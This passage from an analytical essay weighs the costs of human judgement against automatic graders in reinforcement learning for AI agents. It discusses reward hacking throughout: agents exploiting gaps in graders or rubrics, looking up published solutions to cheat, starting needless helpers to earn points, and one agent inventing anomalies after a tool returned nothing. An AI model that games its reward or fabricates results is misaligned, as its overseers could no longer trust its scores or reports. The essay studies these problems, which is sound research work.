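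| It fails when a bank's system responds slowly | Partly, by simulating the bank, if the simulation is realistic |
| The code is hard to extend | Partly, by asking an agent to add further features |
| Customers find the spreadsheet confusing | Partly, by asking some of them to try it |
| New tax rules make the design unsuitable | No, unless somebody can predict the rules |

The tester has to think of the condition first in every one of these cases. The tests in the second to fourth rows take little effort to rerun once they exist, but a developer who has never had trouble with leap years may not write a test for them. Participants in the experiment on silent defects had the same difficulty, and most of those who missed a defect never tested for a specific fault. A tester has to think of the condition only once per task, though, because the same test can then check every rollout, whereas a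 human rater has to think of it again for each run.

A program can measure only part of maintainability. In Zeng and colleagues' benchmark, each request starts from the code that the agent left after the previous one. A developer could use the same design in training and base part of the reward for the first request on how well the second and third went, so that the reward reflects problems that the code causes later. That would make each rollout longer, and agents would learn to prepare for the kinds of extension that the developer chose. The reward would also measure how hard the code is for an agent to extend, and people may find different things difficult.

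Customers' reactions and new tax rules depend on decisions that people haven't made yet. Asking a few customers in advance can help predict their reactions, but it brings human judgement back into the reward and causes the same delay for every rollout that needs an answer. For unforeseen changes, a developer can reward general precautions, such as keeping the tax calculation in one place so it is easy to replace. The developer finds out whether a precaution was worth the extra work only if the rules change.

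## What human judgement of long runs costs

Even when all the evidence is available at the end of a run, someone has to be paid to review it. Several teams have recorded how long their annotators took, and companies that recruit raters advertise what they pay. These figures are enough to roughly estimate the cost of training agents on human verdicts.

### Minutes per run

*Beyond Final Answers* (Badave, Borse and colleagues, 2026) reports the shortest times. Reviewers spent 8 to 12 minutes per run reading 225 runs by agents that monitor industrial equipment. They noted whether the agent had made something up, what kind of fabrication it was and at which step it occurred. The one run the paper prints in full has only four steps. In it, a tool for detecting anomalies returns nothing, but the agent still reports anomalies in a chiller's water flow.

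Three data scientists, each with more than ten years' experience, annotated runs for *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026). They needed about 20 minutes for a customer-service run and 30 minutes for a data-analysis run, even though AI judges had already marked suspected errors and the annotators only had to confirm or reject them. The team skipped runs in which the judges had marked nothing, because the annotators would have had to look for errors from scratch. A full review would therefore take longer.

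For the Who&When dataset, the three experts working with Zhang and colleagues spent 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours on 184 failed runs, or about 27 minutes per run. When an agent had searched the web, the expert had to visit the same websites to find out whether the information was missing or the agent had overlooked it. This average is low for long runs because the team left out most of one system's longest logs.

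Coding runs take much longer to judge. Pisupati and colleagues cite an earlier study in which annotators needed about two hours for each SWE-bench run, although an experienced engineer should need only about one hour to do the task. At equal pay, judging a run would cost about twice as much as having an engineer do the task.

### Run length and reading time

Those coding runs were short by current standards. In August 2025, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu wrote in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* that the average transcript was about 20,000 tokens long on SWE-bench Verified and about 100,000 on a leading developer's training task. They cited Epoch AI's observation that transcripts were growing fivefold a year, and projected 500,000 tokens within a year. They work at Mechanize, which sells training environments, and the 100,000 figure comes from their own experience.

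The table converts these lengths into reading time, at 0.75 words per token and 240 words a minute, and into pay at $50 an hour. The last column uses Erdil and colleagues' proxy for the cost of computing, the $15 per million tokens that customers paid for output from the model Grok 4.

| Length of run | Time to read it once | Cost of reading | Cost of computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 tokens | 1 hour | $52 | $0.30 |
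| 100,000 tokens | 5.2 hours | $260 | $1.50 |
| 500,000 tokens | 26 hours | $1,302 | $7.50 |

At these prices, reading a run costs about 170 times as much as producing it, whatever its length. The true ratio is probably lower, because the last column leaves out the cost of the agent reprocessing its history at every call. But the assumed reading speed is optimistic. OpenAI's raters took 2.5 minutes to read a 600-token passage of a novel, and at that pace 500,000 tokens would take 35 hours. Code is usually slower to read than fiction, though repetitive command output is faster.

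The annotation times are roughly consistent with the table. A typical SWE-bench transcript takes an hour to read, so annotators who spent two hours on a run had about an hour left for checking.

It is uncertain whether the average run has reached 500,000 tokens. The models in *SWE-Marathon* wrote an average of 148,000 tokens a run, not counting the output of their commands. Some runs are far longer. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes MirrorCode, a benchmark in which models write code for weeks at a time.

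### What an hour costs

The median advertised pay for AI training work was $50 an hour on 5 December 2026, based on 3,262 rates from 49 platforms (AITraining.jobs, *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*, 2026). Specialists often earn more. The median for coding work is $60, with a typical range of $35 to $140 (AITraining.jobs, *AI Training Coding Jobs*, 2026). Pay also varies widely by platform, with a median for software roles of $30 on one and $110 on another (AITraining.jobs, *The AI Training Rate Card*).

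Fortune (2026) reports that Mercor, a company that recruits experts to grade AI systems' work, claims to pay an average of $86 an hour and about $2 million a day in total. An AI developer that hires raters through such a company pays more than the raters receive. Sacra, a research firm, puts the contractors' share of Mercor's revenue at 60% to 70%. If that share applied to a rater who earns $50 an hour, the developer would pay $71 to $83 an hour.

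An assumed cost of $50 an hour is therefore low for expert judgement. A developer that paid Mercor's average rate plus its margin would spend well over twice as much.

### A person for every rollout

The most direct way to use human judgement would be to have a person judge every rollout. Erdil and colleagues provide a plausible number of rollouts for one task:

1. The model attempts the task 64 times in a training run, as in the training of DeepSeek-R1.
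2. The developer uses the task in five training runs, including experiments, which makes 64 × 5 = 320 rollouts.
3. At 20 to 30 minutes each, people need 107 to 160 hours to judge them.
4. At $50 an hour, that costs about $5,300 to $8,000.

An automatic check is cheaper than human judgement. For Epoch AI's newsletter, Barber and Denain asked 18 people at AI developers and at start-ups that build AI training environments about prices. Several agreed that a task costs about $200 to $2,000, including its grader, the program or AI judge that scores each attempt. A few especially complex software tasks cost $20,000.

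Erdil and colleagues estimate that the computing for one task costs $2,400, or 320 rollouts at $7.50 each. They argue that developers should spend comparable amounts on tasks and computing, since a poor task wastes the computing. Their company benefits if developers accept this, but the same reasoning applies to human verdicts. If good verdicts made the $2,400 of computing much more useful, spending $5,300 on judging wouldn't be absurd.

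However, comparing the $5,300 to $8,000 for human annotation with the $2,400 for computing understates the cost of human judgement. The annotation times come from customer service and data analysis, while the computing estimate assumes runs of 500,000 tokens, which nobody could read in half an hour. Reading all 320 runs in full would take over 8,000 hours and cost about $417,000.

A grader's main advantage is that the developer pays for it once, whereas every human verdict costs extra. At $17 to $25 per verdict, $200 pays for 8 to 12 verdicts and $2,000 for 80 to 120. If the developer used a task in only one training run, people could judge all 64 attempts for $1,100 to $1,600, which is less than an expensive grader costs. Human judgement becomes more expensive than a grader when the developer reuses the task or the runs get longer.

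Part of the grader's price pays for the task and the environment the agent works in, which the developer needs whether a person or a program judges the result. Barber and Denain report prices of about $20,000 for a replica of a website and about $300,000 for a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack. One such environment can support hundreds of tasks.

Graders also take work to build. Barber and Denain's interviewees considered resistance to reward hacking the most important quality of a task, and one founder said it takes many rounds of revision to achieve. Even then, one interviewee suggested, a developer might discard the task once the model passes it about 70% of the time.

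Human judgement is particularly wasteful on difficult tasks. Several interviewees wanted at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts, because a model learns nothing from a task if every attempt gets the same score. At 25 minutes per run, people would spend about 27 hours judging 64 attempts with one success, nearly all of it on failures. Some failures are obvious and would take less time, but runs that look finished still need a careful check.

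### People for a sample only

RLHF avoids this expense because people judge only a sample of runs and the reward model scores the rest, so the number of human judgements doesn't grow with the number of runs.

Suppose a developer collects 16,000 comparisons, about three quarters as many as WebGPT's team did. Each comparison involves two runs, so people have to judge 32,000. At 20 to 30 minutes per run, this takes 10,700 to 16,000 hours and costs about $0.5 to $0.8 million. A large AI developer can easily afford that. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026, or over $2 million an hour.

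If raters read runs of 500,000 tokens in full, the same 16,000 comparisons would take about 833,000 hours and cost about $42 million. Hiring three raters per comparison to reduce the effect of individual mistakes would raise the cost to $125 million.

A developer could reduce the cost by having each rater rank several attempts at the same task. Ranking four runs gives six pairs, while reading four runs as separate comparisons gives only two. Collecting 16,000 pairs this way would cost about $14 million instead of $42 million. The rater would also need to understand the task only once. But the six pairs contain less information than six separate comparisons, because a rater who misreads one run can get up to three of them wrong. The rater would also have to remember the first run after spending more than 100 hours reading all four.

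These figures hold only if 16,000 comparisons are enough to train a reward model for long runs. WebGPT's reward model scored only short answers with quoted sources. Long runs can fail in many more ways, so a reward model may need more examples to recognise those failures.

### Reading less of the run

Raters given a 500,000-token run (375,000 words) would skim it, search for key terms and look closely at whatever seemed suspicious. At 240 words a minute, a rater can read only about 2% of the run in half an hour, so the verdict depends on whether the rater picks the passages that matter.

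In Zhang, Hwang and Nam's study of web agents, about a quarter of the steps were enough to verify the answer, which suggests that raters can safely skip much of a run. Reading a quarter of a 500,000-token run would still take 6.5 hours, and the 16,000 comparisons would cost about $10 million. However, the runs in the study had about a dozen steps, and finding the right quarter of a run with thousands of steps also takes time.

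An AI judge could choose what the rater reads, as in Counsel. Annotators rejected about a quarter of the 1,131 errors the judges marked, so they spent some of the time saved on false alarms. Counsel doesn't measure how many errors the judges missed, but the industrial dataset gives some indication. Badave and colleagues examined 141 runs in which both an AI judge and a human reviewer had found a problem. The judge missed 15 of the 19 logic errors that reviewers identified, and 10 of the 13 cases where the agent referred to something that didn't exist. It did much better on skipped steps and false facts. A rater who read only what this judge marked would save time but miss many of the subtler errors.

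The rater could also ignore most of the trace and test the result. For the invoice export, testing time would depend on how much the software does, not on how much the agent wrote while building it. At one hour of testing per run, judging all 320 rollouts of a task would cost $16,000, and 16,000 comparisons would cost $1.6 million. Testing is far cheaper than reading, but the rater would miss side effects outside the parts they tested.

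### Fresh comparisons and waiting

Comparisons become less useful as training changes the model, because the reward model has learned from an earlier version's runs and the new version may make mistakes that no rater has seen. Nakano and colleagues suspected a similar mismatch in WebGPT. The remedy is to collect new comparisons during training. Repeating the whole collection five times would cost $2.7 to $4 million at 20 to 30 minutes per run, or about $210 million for 500,000-token runs read in full. Later rounds could be smaller if the model's behaviour had changed in only a few respects.

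A grader can also become outdated when an agent finds a loophole in it. Fixing the loophole corrects the reward for all later rollouts of that task, although the developer may have to repeat some of the training.

Human judgement also takes time, and spending more money can't always shorten it. Mercor pays out $2 million a day, which would cover about 23,000 hours of work at $86 an hour. A workforce of that size could complete 16,000 comparisons of short runs within a day, but would need five weeks for the same number of comparisons of the 500,000-token runs. Five rounds of those longer comparisons would take about half a year.

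The wait is a greater problem if people judge every rollout. Suppose a training run has 1,000 updates, each update waits for the one before, and each rollout takes three hours. The rollouts alone would take 125 days. If raters spent half an hour judging each rollout, they would add about 21 days, provided enough of them were available at any hour. With 64 tasks per update and 64 rollouts per task, 4,096 raters would have to start at the same moment.

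If each rater had to read 500,000 tokens, a verdict would take four working days no matter how many people the developer hired, and 1,000 updates would take about 16 years. Splitting a run between several readers would be faster, but nobody would read all of it, so they could miss a mistake that only shows when someone compares the first hour with the third.

### Where cost rules people out

The table compares the four cases, assuming that the developer trains on 10,000 tasks and uses each for 320 rollouts.

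| What people judge | Working hours | Cost at $50 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 comparisons, 20 to 30 minutes per run | 11,000 to 16,000 | $0.5 to $0.8 million |
| 16,000 comparisons, 500,000-token runs read in full | 833,000 | $42 million |
| Every rollout, 20 to 30 minutes per run | 1.1 to 1.6 million | $53 to $80 million |
| Every rollout, 500,000-token runs read in full | 83 million | $4.2 billion |

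The last case is too expensive. It would occupy about 42,000 people full time for a year and cost four times the $1 billion that, according to Barber and Denain, Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending on environments over a year. Even with the money, a developer would have to wait too long for each update.

The richest developers could pay people to judge every rollout of shorter runs, but that is hard to justify where a good automated grader exists. With graders, the same 10,000 tasks would cost $2 to $20 million, and the developer wouldn't need thousands of raters on call.

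Cost is hardly an obstacle to human comparisons on a sample of short runs, so a large developer that rejects them must have another reason, such as the delay or doubts about the verdicts. A sample of very long runs would cost $42 million. A company with a computing budget of $19 billion could pay that, even several times over, but a university or a small start-up could not. If runs kept growing fivefold a year and raters still read them in full, a sample of the same number of runs would cost about $210 million a year later and $1 billion the year after that.

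All these comparisons assume that a program can do the raters' job. Unit tests and an AI judge may both fail to measure whether customers will understand the exported spreadsheet. In that case, paying people $1.6 million to try out 16,000 pairs of exports for an hour each may be the cheapest way to get a useful reward.

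## Why developers moved to environment-verified rewards

Since late 2024, many large AI developers have trained models for mathematics, coding and tool use largely on automatic rewards, even though they can afford human comparisons for a sample of short runs. One possible reason is that raters misjudge long runs. Another is that automatic checks are cheaper and faster than people. Models may also become more capable when trained against exact checks, because a learned reward model has more weaknesses to exploit.

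These explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | Where automatic rewards should spread first | What developers should do without an exact check |
|---|---|---|
| Raters misjudge long runs | Long agent tasks, while people go on judging short answers | Look for better raters, or avoid training on long runs |
| Checks are cheaper and faster | Tasks with a cheap check and many rollouts, whatever their length | Replace people with AI judges |
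| Exact checks raise capability more | Tasks with a definite answer that models still often get wrong | Train only briefly against a learned reward |

The cost and capability explanations predict much the same order of adoption, so dates alone can't distinguish between them. Whether developers use reward models trained on another AI model's comparisons is better evidence, because these need almost no human labour. A developer who avoids even these must have a reason other than raters' pay.

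### Mathematics came first

Programs computed rewards for reinforcement learning long before people supplied them. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) describes human preferences as a technique for cases where an explicit reward is hard to write. Such a reward was never hard to write for mathematics problems with known answers. When developers let a program mark these problems, they were partly returning to the older practice.

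In September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 solved 74% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students, while GPT-4o solved 12%. o1's performance kept improving with more reinforcement learning. The announcement doesn't describe the reward, but Barber and Denain write that OpenAI trained o1 on mathematics and coding problems with verifiable answers.

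Two months later, *Tulu 3* (2024), a detailed account of how to train an open model, introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", or RLVR. The method keeps the RLHF procedure but replaces the reward model with a function that gives 10 points for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. The team used about 30,000 prompts, half of them mathematics problems with known answers and half instructions with constraints that a program can check. Most answers were limited to 2,048 tokens. The team acknowledged that others had already used this method for mathematics alone.

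The Chinese company DeepSeek followed the same order. Its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes fixed rules for checking answers to mathematics problems and short programming problems, where a computer can run the code against test cases. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company used such rules to train the reasoning model R1-Zero without human-written examples of reasoning. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) attributes the prominence of rule-based rewards to R1's success.

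A person with an answer key could have marked most of the mathematics accurately by comparing final numbers, but the number of answers would have made this difficult. R1-Zero's training had 10,400 updates with 512 answers each, or about 5.3 million answers. At one minute each, marking them would have taken almost 89,000 person-hours.

Raters' trouble with long runs can't be what first led developers to automatic rewards. A rater would have needed hours to read R1-Zero's longest answers, which DeepSeek allowed to reach 32,768 tokens at first and 65,536 later. But the answers grew longer during training, after DeepSeek had chosen the reward, and nobody had to read the reasoning to check the final number.

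### From answers to agents

In February 2025, OpenAI released deep research, an agent that searches the web and writes a report. OpenAI trained it with the same reinforcement learning methods as o1, according to the company's *Introducing deep research*. The agent worked for 5 to 30 minutes at a time, according to Inference by Sequoia's *How OpenAI Built its Groundbreaking Deep Research Product ft. Isa Fulford*, an investor's account of a talk by one of the agent's developers. The team had seen that training on mathematics, science and code also helped in other fields, and wondered what would happen if they trained directly on everyday tasks.

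OpenAI's coding agent followed in May. *Introducing Codex* (OpenAI, 2025) gives a typical working time of 1 to 30 minutes. In September, *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (OpenAI, 2025) described a new version as capable of "independently powering through long, complex tasks". Automatic rewards were well established by then, so developers extended them to runs that were getting longer.

Evidence from public training sets suggests that run length also wasn't the decisive reason developers didn't go back to human comparisons for agents, though it may still be part of the explanation. In *TEV*, Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026) timed Gemini 3.6 Flash on five earlier collections of agent tasks, all graded with tests. The median run times for these collections ranged from half a minute to two minutes, compared with 12.4 minutes for their own collection, which was designed for long tasks. A fast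 model can do a lot in two minutes, but many runs in the earlier collections must have been short enough for a person to review. Erdil and colleagues reported from their own business that commercial developers use longer tasks, so the public sets may not be typical of the largest training runs.

Speed affected the choice of tasks as well as the choice of judge. DeepSeek said it did little large-scale reinforcement learning on software engineering for R1 because evaluation took too long, even though an automatic check was available. A human rater who needs half an hour or more is an even less likely choice. This is some of the best evidence that speed helped drive the move to environment-verified rewards.

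### The reasons developers gave

Developers most often explain their choice by citing exploitation and computing demands. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* recommends rules wherever possible because they are "resistant to manipulation or exploitation". For R1, DeepSeek avoided learned reward models on reasoning tasks after finding them "susceptible to reward hacking during large-scale reinforcement learning". It added that retraining a reward model takes a lot of computing power and complicates the whole process.

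*DeepSeek-R1* also criticises human-written reasoning because it is hard to collect in quantity, introduces "cognitive biases" and may keep a model from finding better methods than people use. This is the closest the company comes to complaining about human error. However, the criticism applies to people who write examples for a model to imitate, while a rater only has to judge what the model produced.

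*K2-Think* (2025), a report on an open reasoning model, justifies RLVR as a way to reduce "the complexity and cost of preference-based alignment". Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues at Meta (2026) argue in *Reasoning over mathematical objects* that researchers across the field chose problems with numerical or multiple-choice answers because these are easy to score and seldom produce a wrong reward. Ease of checking therefore influenced which abilities developers trained, as well as how they rewarded them.

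Some work on long runs comes closer to the problem of human judgement. *VICT* (2026) notes that feedback on individual steps usually requires labels or a learned model, and instead reuses the program that checks the final result. Hu, Pramanick and colleagues write that long tasks are hard to create and verify, and they designed a reward that needs no human labels for individual steps. Both teams object to the labour involved, and neither argues that people would label the steps wrongly, although the annotation studies suggest that they often would.

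OpenAI gave a different reason for not training user preferences into o1's chain of thought. It wanted to be able to monitor that text for signs of manipulation. Like Google's policy of not penalising written reasoning, this decision doesn't rule out having humans judge the result.

The details of two training projects matter more than any of these statements, because in both, AI models made comparisons that human raters would have made in the original form of RLHF. The *Tulu 3* team used GPT-4o to make the comparisons for its synthetic preference data. For R1's helpfulness reward, DeepSeek had its own V3 model judge each pair of answers four times, with the order of the answers randomised, and kept 66,000 pairs in which one answer was clearly better.

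Exploitation and computing costs can therefore explain why DeepSeek preferred rules to a reward model of this kind, but human mistakes and wages can't directly explain it. Wages may still explain why developers used AI comparisons instead of human ones.

This documentary evidence is useful but incomplete. OpenAI doesn't explain in its announcements why it chose its rewards. Most of the candid accounts come from teams that publish their models, and some of these teams have less money for raters than the largest companies. A team's silence about rater error is also weak evidence that the error didn't matter, because a team that trained on mathematics with known answers had no reason to discuss how well people judge a three-hour agent run.

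### Capability and exploitation

R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9% as DeepSeek trained it with rewards from exact checks. But DeepSeek reports no matching run with a learned reward, so the increase doesn't show that rules worked better than a reward model would have.

*Tulu 3* made a more direct comparison, training on school mathematics problems with the verifiable reward alone and then with a reward model's scores added. The verifiable reward alone gave better results, and adding the scores made performance noisier. This shows that one particular reward model's scores were unhelpful on one kind of problem. However, training went best when the network that predicts future reward started as a copy of that reward model.

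The final gains in *Tulu 3* were modest:

| | Before RLVR | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, school mathematics | 84.3 | 87.6 |
| Smaller model, competition mathematics | 42.0 | 43.7 |
| Smaller model, safety | 87.2 | 85.5 |
| Smaller model, average of all tests | 64.4 | 64.8 |
| Larger model, average of all tests | 75.9 | 76.0 |

The model improved on what the reward measured but got slightly worse on safety, which the reward didn't measure. The team also found that average scores usually fell as training moved a model further from its starting point. Even when the reward comes from an exact check, a model can be overtrained on a narrow target.

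DeepSeek's use of learned rewards fits the capability explanation better. The last stage of R1's training had 1,700 updates, and DeepSeek included preference-based rewards only in the final 400 because training on them for longer could lead to reward hacking. Labelling cost can't explain this limit, because DeepSeek had already built the reward model, using AI judgements.

The results of that last stage also give a reason to keep learned rewards. R1's score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which an AI judge compares chat answers, rose from 62.1 to 87.6, while its AIME accuracy rose only from 78.1% to 79.8%. The stage also included reasoning tasks, so the preference reward may not explain all of the improvement. Still, the largest improvements came in the kind of answer that DeepSeek had no exact way to check.

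Gains after training with a correct reward don't prove that the reward's correctness caused them. *Sailing by the Stars* cites work in which random and even incorrect rewards improved some models, including Qwen2.5-Math, about as much as correct ones. For such models, training may mainly bring out abilities they already have.

A good AI judge can do better than fixed rules. Aggarwal and colleagues examined 168 cases in which a rule-based checker and OpenAI's o3 disagreed about whether two mathematical expressions were equivalent. Human labels matched o3's verdict in 94% of them. The team then trained a language model to compare answers and used its judgements as the reward. On mathematics, physics and instruction-following tasks, this reward worked better than either a conventional reward model or rule-based checking. But the team had trained the judge on problems with verifiable answers,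 so exact checks remained part of the method.

### Where no exact check exists

If cost explains the move, developers should use AI judges where fixed rules are unavailable, and many do. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) reports that the training tasks for deep research ranged from questions with known answers to open-ended tasks with rubrics, and that an AI model that reasons before grading marked both kinds. So one of the first widely used agents trained this way depended partly on an AI judge's reading of a rubric.

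The Chinese company Moonshot AI also trained its Kimi models on a mixture of verifiable and non-verifiable tasks. It treats mathematics and competition programming as verifiable and research reports as non-verifiable. Its K2 model evaluates its own outputs on non-verifiable tasks against rubrics. An AI judge also assesses simulated runs in which K2 uses tools, and the company keeps the good runs as training data.

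*AgentOmnia* (2026) describes a system that evaluates each run with a rule, a rubric or both. If a rule-based check crashes, an AI judge takes over so that training can continue. AI judges cost less than human raters, but they use so much computing power that they have become one of the main limits on the speed of rubric-based training.

*Agent World Model* (2026) combines two checks in its reward because judging only the outcome may not teach an agent to use its tools properly. A program stops the run and gives a reward of −1 as soon as the agent makes a badly formatted tool call. If the run ends normally, an AI judge decides whether the agent accomplished the task, with help from code that inspects the result.

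Models can also exploit rubrics. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes two faults. The judge may mark a criterion as met when it isn't, or the rubric may omit something important. A better judge would correct only the first. In the invoice export example, even a perfect judge would approve a confusing spreadsheet if the rubric asked only for correct totals.

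A developer can avoid rubrics by training only on questions with known answers, but then the model may not learn the skills its users need. The Chinese company StepFun argues in its *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) that search puzzles with a single answer don't prepare an agent for open-ended research. Such research requires the agent to work out what the user wants and to organise and cross-check what it finds.

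Human preferences still play a role in agent training. OpenAI's announcement of the first Codex model describes alignment with "human coding preferences and standards" as a primary goal, though the model also learned to run tests until they passed. The announcement doesn't explain how those preferences entered the reward. OpenAI also tells users that they must still review the agent's code before using it, which would be unnecessary if passing tests were enough to show that the code was good.

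DeepSeek was more cautious with tasks that lack a reliable signal, such as writing. It had people create examples for the model to imitate and ran only a few hundred reinforcement learning updates. The capability explanation predicts this caution, while the widespread use of AI judges fits the cost explanation. DeepSeek and the Tulu team used AI judges even for short open-ended answers, which human raters judge comparatively well. If rater error on long runs were the main concern, developers would presumably have kept more people on those short answers.

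Developers can also train AI judges on test results instead of human verdicts. *SWE-Critix* (2026) trains a model to read a coding agent's run and judge whether it succeeded. For 91.3% of the training data, the only label is whether the code passed its unit tests. The judge receives a reward of +1 when its answer matches the test result and −1 otherwise. Once trained, it can assess runs that have no tests, but it will also have learned to approve faults that the original tests missed.

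### What people do before the run

Automatic grading still takes a lot of human work. In Barber and Denain's 18 interviews, people at AI developers and at companies that sell training environments said that an expert writes the instructions and a grader for each task. One founder thought that knowledge of the task's field and skill at instructing models mattered more for this work than machine learning expertise. A researcher said that task writers should also know how people use the tools in practice.

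Someone then has to check the task. If the model never succeeds, the task may be impossible, so a second person may try to solve it without seeing the answer. Reviewers also look for ways the agent could cheat. In a coding task taken from a public project, for example, the agent might search the web for the published solution or find it in later versions of the code.

Several interviewees found this supervision harder than recruiting experts. One founder called maintaining quality while producing more tasks "the number one bottleneck". A researcher worried that contractors might hand their work to a language model and that nobody would properly check the result. Employers had similar problems with raters, but a careless task writer can do more damage because the same grader scores every attempt at a task.

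Mercor, Surge, Handshake and Turing used to sell mainly human-labelled data and now also sell training environments. One founder said their main advantage is being able to quickly find enough people for a large project. The first environments covered mathematics and coding, and several interviewees expected rapid growth in office tasks such as filing expense reports and updating customer records. These tasks leave results in a database or a document, where a program can often check them.

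The interviewees were anonymous, and some sell environments, which gives those sellers an interest in presenting good environments as hard to make. Their accounts are still the best available evidence on current practice, particularly where people from several kinds of company agreed.

Developers thus no longer use people to score most individual runs, but still rely on them to decide what counts as success. For the invoice export, an expert could write a test of the company's rounding rule, which would then be used to score hundreds of rollouts. The expert also decides what to test before seeing the agent's confident report, which might otherwise make checking seem unnecessary.

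Deciding in advance has a serious drawback, because the expert can't respond to what the agent does. A rater who opens the finished program may notice that a customer's record has disappeared, even if nobody thought to forbid it. The grader will miss this unless its author anticipated it. A gap in a grader affects every attempt in the same way, unlike raters' careless slips, so training favours any attempt that exploits it.

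Developers therefore still need people to read some runs, but now to find faults in the grader so that it can be revised. Barber and Denain also found interest in tools that let researchers inspect a run and change it to give feedback. One researcher pointed out that many programs may pass the same tests although some are better designed. Somebody has to notice that difference before a grader can account for it.

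Some of this review can be automated. *Reward Engine* (2026) tests a reward against counterexamples before using it. It accepts a repair only if the reward still handles the earlier cases correctly, and then keeps the reward fixed while it is in use. Hu, Pramanick and colleagues admit a task to their collection only if 14 attempts to game it all score zero. They also use coding agents to write programs that generate new tasks, but people still choose the kinds of work to include and the rules for a valid task.

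An exact measurement can also be a bad target. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) introduces a system in which one agent divides a task among several others. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) gives the coordinating agent's reward as:

reward = task result + λ₁ × speedup from parallel work + λ₂ × share of helpers that finish

During training, the developers gradually reduce λ₁ and λ₂ to zero. The extra terms encourage the agent to try parallel work early on, but if they remained, it could earn points by starting helpers it didn't need. Although a program can count finished helpers perfectly, a person still had to foresee that rewarding the count would encourage the wrong behaviour. According to the survey, the public material doesn't contain enough detail for others to reproduce the method.

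### Cost and error together

The best argument for the rater-error explanation comes from the way agents learn. DeepSeek and many later developers use a method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same task:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose an agent makes 64 attempts at a hard task and only one works. If a rater approves 10% of the failed attempts, about six failures get the same positive advantage as the one success. Failures then receive roughly 86% of the total positive advantage. Even if the rater wrongly approves only 1% of failures, they still receive almost 40% of it across many such tasks.

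A rater who is accurate enough for chat answers could therefore be a poor judge of difficult agent tasks, where successes are rare. Long runs make this worse by giving the rater more chances to overlook a fault. This is a good reason not to return to human verdicts for agents, whatever first led developers to automatic checks. However, a faulty automatic grader has the same problem when successes are rare, and the developers' reports give no false-approval rates for people judging long runs.

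Low success rates also favour detailed, automated checks. If an agent succeeds 5% of the time and makes eight attempts, all eight fail in 66% of cases (0.95⁸), and GRPO gets no training signal from them. At a 1% success rate, all eight fail in 92% of cases. Hu, Pramanick and colleagues solve this by checking the agent's files after every turn and adding up to 0.25 points for partial progress. A person could in principle also give partial credit, but would have to inspect every failed attempt closely enough to rank it.

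The cost explanation fits well with the early use of automatic rewards on mathematics, where people could have marked the answers accurately but far too slowly. It also fits the replacement of raters with AI judges on open-ended tasks. It fits less well with DeepSeek's decision to limit the use of a reward model that the company had already paid for. The capability explanation accounts for that decision, but it does not easily explain the strong results of AI judges or the gains some models made from random rewards.

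Cost and rater error are hard to separate because longer runs increase both. A rater with ten hours will usually find more faults than one with thirty minutes. A developer who calls human judgement unreliable may therefore mean that the verdicts they can afford aren't accurate enough. Another developer could be describing the same raters and runs when they call human judgement too expensive, if they mean that accurate verdicts cost too much.

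Rater error can also lead to reward hacking. A reward model trained on raters' judgments learns to miss the flaws they missed, and the agent then learns to exploit those flaws. Developers who say they avoid reward models because of hacking may therefore be responding partly to human mistakes, at least when the models were trained on human comparisons.

The causes can be distinguished in extreme cases. People with an answer key can mark a short mathematics problem almost perfectly, so cost or capability must explain why developers use a program instead. When a trace leaves out a deleted file, the problem is missing evidence. Much of agents' current work, including the invoice export, lies between these extremes. To find out which cause matters most there, a developer could train the same agent twice on long tasks, once with automatic checks and once with verdicts from experts who had ample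 time. The developer could then compare the results on tests used in neither training run. None of the reports discussed here includes such a comparison.
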